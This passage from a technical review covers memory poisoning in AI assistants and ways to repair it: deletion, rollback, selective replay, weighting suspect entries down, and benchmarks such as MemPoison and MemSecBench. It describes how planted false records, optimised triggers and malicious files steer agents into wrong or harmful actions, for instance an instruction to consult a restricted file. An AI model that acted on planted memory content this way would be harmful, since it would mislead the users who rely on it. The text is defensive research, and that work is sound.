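| 7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2 | $28 + 18 = 46$ dollars |

A better model can't do more with the first two summaries, because they are compatible with many different true totals.

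Kwon tested this with 32 arithmetic problems, in four steps:

1. The model receives a problem with one false intermediate figure and commits to a wrong answer.
2. Over up to eight more turns, the conversation reuses the false figure without recalculating it.
3. Software condenses the conversation into a short note. Every design has the same character budget.
4. A new session receives only the note and a correction that names the faulty part without giving the answer.

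The reclaim rate is the share of trials in which the model then gives exactly the right answer.

| What the note contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The items and the wrong total | 61–85% | 100% |
| The items only | 99% | 100% |
| The wrong total, without the items | 0–1% | 0% |
| The same, padded with neutral text | 0% | 0% |

The padded notes were at least as long as the notes with the items, so length alone doesn't explain the recovery. Llama also did better with the items alone than with both the items and the wrong total, so a false conclusion can mislead a weak model even when the notes include the evidence against it.

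On logic puzzles, Grok recovered the answer in 42–50% of trials from notes that contained a distorted clue and lacked the full set of clues, compared with 12% when it had only the list of possible answers. A capable model can therefore sometimes repair an error from partial evidence.

### When a wrong memory is worse than none

The zeros for arithmetic follow from the set-up, as Kwon acknowledges, since no model can recalculate a total from figures it doesn't have. It is unclear what the model does instead. Kwon compared the note containing only the wrong total with an empty note, giving the same correction with each. In a further test, the model had to enter a number and could not decline.

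| Model | Wrong answer, note with wrong total | Wrong answer, empty note | Repeated the stored total when it had to enter a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

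Kwon's claim that a lossy memory is worse than an empty one therefore holds for four of the eight models when they can answer freely. The other four declined to answer with either note, but when they had to enter a number, they usually gave the stored one. With an empty note, models forced to answer also made up wrong numbers, but none matched the planted total. That difference matters in an attack because the attacker chooses the planted number.

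The tendency to answer also varies with the task. In a test with real booking dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong time in 49% of trials when the note contained one, and never with an empty note. It marked each wrong time as unverified, but a program that reads only the answer field could miss the warning. In a customer-service test, GPT-5.4 always passed the case to a person when it had that option, but made the wrong exchange 79% of the time when it didn't.

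The claim is only about recovering one answer. Emptying Ines's whole summary would remove the false line, but it would also remove the budget and the rule about asking her before any payment.

### What a summariser has to keep

Keeping the items works only if they all fit. Kwon's notes had room for about five items at 300 characters and about 14 at 600. If even one item was missing, no model recovered the exact total. In all 96 trials, Claude Opus 4.8 presented the sum of the remaining items as the full total. When the note also showed how many of the original items it contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only six.

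Ordinary code can catch this problem before the system discards the conversation by recalculating the answer from the new note and comparing it with the answer from the full list. This check flagged all 456 incomplete notes. It works for sums, but no similar calculation can check whether a hall is open.

Kwon also wrote the templates knowing which details would matter, while a summariser has to guess. Changing only the model that wrote the memory, from Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised the reclaim rate for a standard running summary from 38% to 88%. Capable summarisers often keep the figures without a special instruction. In Mem0, switching to Sonnet didn't help (25% with Llama, 12% with Sonnet), because it extracted even more figures and the important ones were hard to find among them.

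In a harder test, the answer depended on one unremarkable rule, such as an exemption, in about 25 turns of chat. The reclaim rate for ordinary summaries fell from 46% to zero as the length limit tightened. When the summariser was prompted to keep whatever a later reader would need to recalculate the answer, the rate stayed between 56% and 82%.

### Reversible and irreversible summarising

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat summarising as a trade-off between the size of a memory and the errors it causes later, known in information theory as a rate–distortion problem. They call compression reversible if the system can recover what it dropped when that is needed to answer a later question. A summary that replaces the conversation is irreversible, but a system that also keeps the conversation in a searchable archive can go back to the original words.

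One experiment compared summaries with an archive of the original text. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document in chunks and then answered questions about 12 facts in it. One version repeatedly replaced its working memory with a new summary. The other kept every chunk and retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall was about 95% with the archive and 33–56% with the summaries, and it was lowest when the model summarised most often.

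Colaco and Lahjouji predict that under repeated irreversible summarising, errors grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries. If each summary lost the same share of the remaining facts, error growth would slow, because each round would remove fewer facts than the one before. For errors to accelerate, later summaries would have to lose a larger share or add new mistakes. The experiment doesn't clearly show this acceleration, since the summaries lost roughly half the facts or more at every frequency tested. It does show a large advantage for the archive, though the archive also stored far more text.

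Kwon tested more directly how a false figure spreads. A model kept a running total of purchases, starting with a false subtotal planted in the first step. At each later step, it received only a 200-character note from the previous one. When the notes contained the total but not the items, Llama gave a wrong total in an average of 7.3 of eight steps, and a correction at the end never restored the right total. Without the planted error, all totals were correct. When the notes listed the items, the correction restored the right total in 75% of chains with four purchases but in none with eight, because the list no longer fit in the note.

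An archive removes that limit only if the system can find the right passage. In Kwon's tests, searching the stored conversation for the original items led to the right answer in 9% of trials, about the same as searching with the words of the correction (6%). The conversation stated the items once, then repeated the wrong total many times. In Colaco and Lahjouji's document, by contrast, the retrieved chunk usually contained the relevant fact.

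### When the stored evidence is false too

Kwon's items were true, and only the subtotal was false. A planted fact about the world can be harder to correct. If Ines's assistant rechecks the venue guide to see whether the Corn Hall is shut, it will find the attacker's sentence and may treat it as confirmation. Colaco and Lahjouji likewise note that reversibility offers little defence once the system retrieves the poisoned item.

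In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted plausible wrong values in an assistant's memory and compared the results with those of harmless edits to the same records. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by 10 points when another record or image did.

Their system also has the model diagnose its own errors by tracing each answer back through its memory. Without outside feedback, the model found no error in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. Even when told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its reasoning, because the false record seemed to support the answer. For questions about a sum or count across several sessions, it usually searched for a record of the total instead of the individual items.

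Jiang and colleagues conclude that an error stated consistently throughout memory probably needs an outside signal to correct it. For Ines, that could be an email from the hall's manager. It could also be her own statement that the hall is open, so the assistant wouldn't have to infer it. Kwon gave models the correct total along with the note that contained only the wrong one. Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always adopted the correct total, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 22% of trials and declined to answer in the rest.

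A system that accepts corrections this readily can also accept false ones. Having the items also helps prevent this. When Sonnet and Opus had them, they rejected every wrong total that the user confidently asserted. They still gave the right answer in 90–100% of trials when given a fabricated list of items or pressured for four turns, but Llama did so in at most 27%.

### Repairs that last

A right answer after a correction shows only that the model used the correction once. The repair lasts only if the correction gets into memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, it did not when the change took place outside the conversation.

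In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting users' own dubious claims, such as the claim that throwing belongings away is always wrong. After two turns of correction, they started a new chat and checked whether the agent still relied on the claim. The agents were HERMES and OpenClaw, both running MiniMax-M3.

| Correction | Later chats that relied on the claim, HERMES | OpenClaw |
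|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the saved note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The user tells the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking for an edit to the note worked better than taking the claim back. It reduced failures to about the level seen in runs where the agent had never saved the claim (30.0% for HERMES and 32.6% for OpenClaw). Yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of edit requests. The agents had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so these averages are weak evidence of how well editing works on any one false note. Treating every note as unverified worked best, but it could make an agent ignore true preferences, an effect the study did not measure.

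The false entry must also be deleted, or at least kept from reaching the model. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents relapsed after a verbal correction when a later task retrieved the false entry. If the false entry is in a summary, the model rereads it every cycle.

A correction is more effective when it restores the right information than when it only removes the false entry. *StateWise* (2026) reports that removing a wrong record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. After each planted error had led to a wrong answer, Jiang and colleagues restored the affected fact and asked the question again. This fixed 209 of 212 answers, leaving aside 55 that chance or the harmless edits could explain. The planted errors included both false records and records that the system had failed to retrieve. The team discarded every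 repair before the next question, so the result doesn't show how long a repair lasts.

If Ines tells her assistant that the Corn Hall is open, the next summary should therefore replace the line about repairs with a line recording that the hall is open, that Ines said so, and when she said it. The assistant also has to correct the venue line and the poster, which it based on the false closure. It should still have access to the manager's email, or a link to it, because it may open the same venue guide again next month.

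## What do deletion, rollback and replay restore?

Deleting a false entry usually restores an assistant's answers if the entry is separate from the rest of the memory and nothing else depends on it. A memory summary rarely meets those conditions. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so by the time anyone identifies the false source, several later summaries may depend on it. To repair them, a system generally has to roll back to a version from before the attack and redo the work since then.

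### One false sentence, three later summaries

Ines's example continues for one more cycle. The false closure entered summary 2 from the venue guide, and the poster followed in cycle 3. In cycle 4, Ines writes that she expects 190 guests instead of 180. The model updates the number and drops the line about repairs because the venue looks settled.

```
False sentence in the venue guide
  └─ Summary 2: Corn Hall shut in May, Lido Rooms first choice
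       └─ Summary 3: the same, plus a poster naming the Lido Rooms
            ├─ The poster itself
            └─ Summary 4: venue Lido Rooms, poster drafted, 190 guests
```

A search of summary 4 for the false sentence would find nothing, but the summary still contains the wrong hall. It also contains the new number of guests, which is correct and does not appear in any earlier summary. A good repair would remove the hall and keep the number.

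The table compares four repairs on this chain.

| Repair | What it needs to know | What Ines's memory loses | What may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the false entry | Which text is false | Only that text | The venue line and the poster |
| Roll back to summary 1 | When the falsehood arrived | Everything learned since, including the 190 guests | Nothing in the summary |
| Withdraw everything derived from the guide, then replay the clean events | The false source and a full record of what came from it | Whatever the replay can't rebuild | Anything the record missed |
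| Gradually weaken suspect entries | A reliable sign that an entry is suspect | True entries that look suspect | Falsehoods that look ordinary |

Deletion, rollback and replay canntake back a message that the assistant has already sent. If it wrote to the Lido Rooms in cycle 3, someone still has to cancel.

### Deleting the entry

In *MemPoison*, Gao tested deletion using 1,227 hand-checked cases. In each case, Gao planted false content in an agent's memory, then asked a question that the agent should answer differently with clean memory than with poisoned memory. When the agent gave the attacker's answer, Gao deleted the planted records from the store, reran the search and repeated the question.

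| Planted content | Answers that became clean after deletion |
|---|---|
| One record that is harmful by itself | 96.4% |
| Several harmless-looking records that mislead in combination | 90.5% |
| One record that matters only in a particular situation | 93.1% |

The second search was a useful precaution because deleting a record frees a place in the model's context, and the record that fills it could have changed the answer again.

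The test had advantages that someone repairing summary 4 would lack. Gao knew exactly which records were planted and deleted them all, even where the memory system had turned one false message into several records. The question also came soon after the planting, before the agent could do other work and base new records on the false ones. And the true records were still in the store, so the agent could answer from them. If Ines's assistant deletes "venue Lido Rooms" from summary 4, it has no venue at all, because the line with the Corn Hall's price never got into the summary.

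Deleting only part of a falsehood helps less than deleting all of it. In a related test, Gao removed records only from the model's context and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the attacker's. Removing both halves of a two-part falsehood lowered the score by 0.48. The published figures imply that removing just one half lowered it by about 0.33 on average.

Deletion is likely to be incomplete when false content has been copied elsewhere in memory. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that acts on planted content may write a record of that action into memory, and deleting the original entry leaves that record in place.

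Software can hold other copies of a deleted memory in conversation logs, search indexes, caches and backups. A system like Codex, which merges raw notes into one memory file, might restore a deleted line at the next merge if the raw notes still contain it. A test of deletion therefore has to search each of these places, and search them again after the next update.

### Rolling back to a snapshot

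A rollback replaces the current memory with a copy the system saved earlier. The operator needs to know only when the false content arrived, not which lines are false or what they influenced. For Ines, the last safe copy is summary 1. Restoring it removes the closure and the wrong hall, but also the guide's accurate prices and the 190 guests.

Rollback loses more true content the longer it is delayed. After two cycles the loss may be a few lines, but a planted entry can sit unread for months before it does any visible harm. An operator who is unsure when the entry was planted has to choose between a recent copy that may contain the falsehood and an older one that is missing more true content.

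A system that has kept the original inputs can recover some of the loss by running the later cycles again without the false sentence:

$$S_2' = f(S_1, X_2), \qquad S_3' = f(S_2', X_3'), \qquad S_4' = f(S_3', X_4')$$

$X_2$ is the material from cycle 2 with the false sentence removed. $X_3'$ and $X_4'$ are the later inputs without anything the assistant wrote because of the falsehood. For example, the conversation in cycle 3 includes the assistant's draft of the poster, and replaying it unchanged would put the Lido Rooms back into the summary. The assistant therefore has to draft the poster again from $S_2'$.

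Replay requires at least one model call for every cycle since the snapshot. The resulting summary may also differ from the one that a clean history would have produced, because a model can summarise the same text differently on each run.

### Replaying only what the false source touched

Most of a long history may have nothing to do with the false source, so replaying all of it is wasteful. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a system that replays only the affected part. For every memory, it records which messages, tool results and earlier memories went into it. Once someone names the bad source, the repair has four steps:

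1. Follow the records forward from the bad source to every memory derived from it, directly or through other memories.
2. Withdraw all of those memories.
3. Rerun the steps that wrote them, with the bad material removed from their input.
4. If a step can't safely run again, return to a snapshot and replay everything after it.

Step 4 covers cases where the bad source changed what the agent did next, so that removing a sentence from the input isn't enough.

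Uyar argues that the repaired memory is independent of the bad source if four conditions hold. All influence between sessions must pass through recorded memories, the records must be complete, the list of bad sources must include every one, and rerunning a step on the same input must give the same output. The last condition is the hardest to meet with a language model.

The main comparison used fixed rules in place of a language model so anyone could reproduce it exactly. It covered eight chains of tasks, each with four sessions. The attack came in the first session, and the agent did ordinary work in the second. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent could use an honest fact from earlier. The table gives the results for openly worded attacks.

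| Repair | Attack still worked | Honest fact used correctly | Model calls after detection, separate entries | Model calls after detection, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Erase the whole memory | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdraw derived memories, no replay | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and replay everything since | 0% | 75% | 17 | 17 |
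| Selective replay | 0% | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Unrepaired runs also took eight calls, so the repair itself seems to add about one call with selective replay and nine with a rollback. The third column doesn't simply measure how much a repair deleted, because unrepaired runs scored zero there even though those agents still had their full memory.

Deleting the source stopped the attack here because Uyar's version of deletion discarded everything the agent had carried forward. The experiment did not test deleting the guide while leaving summaries 2 to 4 in place.

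Replay can restore valid information after a repair withdraws memories. In a travel task, the agent read a malicious reference file and then saved two notes. One was an instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements, and the other was a genuine limit on meal expenses. The repair withdrew four memories and reran two writing steps, after which the bad instruction was gone and the meal limit was available again.

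Uyar also ran that task and one other with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, three times each with the repair and three times each without it. The attack worked in all six unrepaired runs and in none of the six repaired ones, and every repaired run also answered the question about the honest fact. Zero failures in six runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. Uyar selected the two tasks as the strongest settings, and both stored memories as separate entries. Live runs with rolling summaries were less stable, and Uyar does not report figures for them.

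On rolling summaries, selective replay always fell back to a full rollback, so it needed 17 calls. In Ines's chain, for example, summaries 2, 3 and 4 all descend from the venue guide, so the system has to withdraw all three and redo every cycle since the attack. If the assistant stored the number of guests as a separate entry with Ines's message as its only parent, a repair could leave that entry alone. Developers who want repairs to take fewer calls therefore have a reason to keep facts in separate entries, each with its own source, and to write the readable summary from those entries.

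Someone still has to find the bad source. Uyar's system takes it as an input, usually a single malicious file. Recording sources when memories are written makes later tracing possible, but a record that the closure came from a venue guide doesn't show that the guide was wrong.

### Weakening entries that look suspect

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a system that does not require anyone to identify the bad source. DREAM gives each memory entry a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and ranks entries for retrieval by $w$ times their similarity to the query. Between tasks, it looks for suspect entries and lowers their weights, so they gradually stop reaching the model.

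To find suspects, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its text. It then scores how close the noisy version stays to the original and how it compares with the average of the whole store. An entry whose score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean becomes more suspect. Its weight then falls:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\, e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

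Here $s$ is how suspect the entry is, and $c$ is how useful it has been in past tasks, both from 0 to 1. In the tests with medical records, $\lambda_0$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 10. For an entry with $s = 0.2$ and no record of usefulness, $\lambda = 0.4 \times 3 \times 1 = 1.2$. One round reduces its weight from 1 to 0.30, and a second round with the same $\lambda$ reduces it to 0.09. Entries that pass the check and have a usefulness above 0.5 regain weight.

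DREAM was tested on an agent using GPT-5.4-mini that answered questions about patient records. It cut the end-to-end success of AgentPoison, which plants entries that respond to a specially optimised trigger, from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. Against MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries, it cut success from 90.7% to 1.6%. DREAM was less effective on general-knowledge questions, where MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time. A baseline in which a language model audited the retrieved memories reduced that to zero, but its accuracy was lower (52.5% against DREAM's 58.4%).

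These figures use the settings that gave the best accuracy on the same tasks, so they probably overstate how well DREAM would do on new tasks. For the general-knowledge agent, raising the setting $k$ from 15 to 25 cut accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%.

It is also unclear what the noise test detects. Random noise of equal strength in every direction turns an embedding by an amount that depends on the embedding's length, not on what the text says. One of the three parts of the score is calculated entirely from another, yet Liu and colleagues report that it separates poisoned entries from honest ones much better than the part it is calculated from. The noise does help, because without it the attack on patient records succeeded 99.5% of the time. But AgentPoison's optimised triggers may give entries unusual embeddings that a plain falsehood would not have. Frias found that a sentence and its opposite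 can have nearly the same embedding, so the test might barely distinguish "Corn Hall shut in May" from "Corn Hall open in May".

Honest entries can lose weight as well. The cut-off is relative to the store's average, so if the scores followed a bell curve, it would flag about a fifth of the entries in a clean memory. The formula also weakens entries that look normal but have not yet proved useful. With $s = 0$ and $c = 0$, an entry keeps 67% of its weight each round and has 2% left after ten rounds. Ines's rule about payments matters only when a payment comes up, so its survival might depend on its starting usefulness score. Honest entries stay near full weight in the paper's plots, but the plots don't show rarely used entries separately.

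DREAM keeps weakened entries in the store, so weakening the wrong entry is easier to reverse than deleting it. But it can't do much for a summary that the model reads in full, because a single text has no ranking from which a false line could drop out.

### A score that penalises both failures

A repair can fail by leaving false content or by destroying true content, and a score that counted only one would reward a useless method. PurgeBench is a benchmark that combines both with a third measure, whether deleted content returns. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, gives the formula:

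$$\text{score} = \frac{2ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

$ER$ is the share of false content that the repair removes, $UR$ measures how much useful memory remains, and $RR$ measures resistance to re-emergence. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. The score is therefore zero both for doing nothing, which makes $ER$ zero, and for wiping the memory, which makes $UR$ zero.

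Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair of Ines's assistant removes eight of ten false entries and keeps 18 of 20 true ones. Then $ER = 0.8$, $UR = 0.9$ and their harmonic mean is $1.44 / 1.7 = 0.85$. If half of the deleted entries come back when the system rebuilds its notes from an old log, then $RR = 0.5$ and the final score is 0.42.

Munirathinam planted 30 false entries of five kinds in a memory store and compared seven repair procedures. The best procedure deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted, and it scored 0.64. A repair that used the content detectors of Agent Memory Guard, an open-source security tool, scored 0.036.

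The detectors look for leaked secrets and wording typical of planted instructions, but the planted entries were plausible statements. Karunanidhi's screening blocked none of 360 invented chat exchanges for the same reason. Because the score uses a harmonic mean, a low removal rate makes it low even if the repair does no harm. A procedure that removed one of the 30 false entries and kept every true one would have an ordinary average of 0.52 but a harmonic mean of 0.065, before any deduction for re-emergence.

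Deleting by source worked on four of the five kinds, including entries that Munirathinam calls laundered. Those entries must still have had an untrusted label in the store's records. A summary that attributes the false approval to the user, as happened in Dabirsiaghi's tests, would not have that label.

The fifth kind was a false instruction inside an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source. No procedure removed any of these without destroying the memory, because deleting the entry also deletes the true fact beside it. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. A merged summary has the same problem on a larger scale, because it is a single trusted text that is mostly true. Munirathinam suggests cutting out only the false span. That would help with an inserted sentence, but not with a conclusion the assistant wrote itself, such as "venue Lido Rooms".

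Munirathinam developed both the benchmark and the memory software that did best on it, and ran the comparison on one store. Deleting by source had a large advantage over content detection, which agrees with other studies, but the exact scores need an independent test.

### Removing the falsehood without losing the rest

*MemSecBench* gives the broadest evidence on repair, and in its tests the agents had to find the false content themselves. Its 310 cases come from 48 everyday settings, such as paying a supplier or sharing data about a smart home. The study ran every case on 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and HERMES), four memory systems and three language models.

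Each case begins with a task in which the agent encounters the planted content. If the content gets into memory, the researchers copy the poisoned state twice so that they can run two tests without one affecting the other. In one test, the agent does a later task in which the false memory could cause harm. In the other, it is asked to repair its memory, in the same words in every case and without being told what is false.

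The first branch shows how many attacks remain at each stage. The rates are averages over the 24 configurations.

| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote or updated a memory | 91.1% |
| The false content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
| The agent recalled it in the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% |
| The full chain ended in the harm defined for the case | 50.3% |

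The largest drop, 22 points, comes between recalling the content and adopting it. Once an agent adopted a false memory, harm nearly always followed.

In the second branch, agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but kept all the required honest memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. By subtraction, 30.2% of repairs dealt with the false content but lost required honest memories, 6.4% kept those memories but left the false content, and 7.3% failed at both. Most failed repairs therefore lost required honest memories, and this was the only fault in more than two thirds of all failures.

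Gao's deletions restored clean answers far more often, but the tasks differed. Gao removed known records and left the others untouched, while these agents had to decide what was false and edit their own memory. Losing even one required memory also counted as failing to keep honest content, so the rate doesn't measure how much a typical repair destroyed.

The agent software made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of poisoned cases and HERMES repaired 24.0%. Both figures are based on 267 cases, so chance can't explain the gap. Replacing A-MEM with Mem0 raised the rate to 62.0% for HERMES but lowered it to 86.0% for OpenClaw. Smaller differences are less reliable, because each case ran only once per configuration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models under test, also judged most stages. It agreed with each of two human annotators on about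 91% of a sample of 500 records.

If Ines's assistant rewrites summary 4 to correct the venue but drops the rule about asking her before any payment, the repair may leave her worse off than the attack did. Comparing the repair with summary 1 would expose the missing rule, which predates the falsehood, but not the loss of the guest count of 190, which appears only in the poisoned summary. The system therefore has to keep the poisoned version until someone has checked the repair against it. Munirathinam's tool allows this by making deletions reversible by default. The false text then stays in storage, so the software has to keep it out of every later search and summary.
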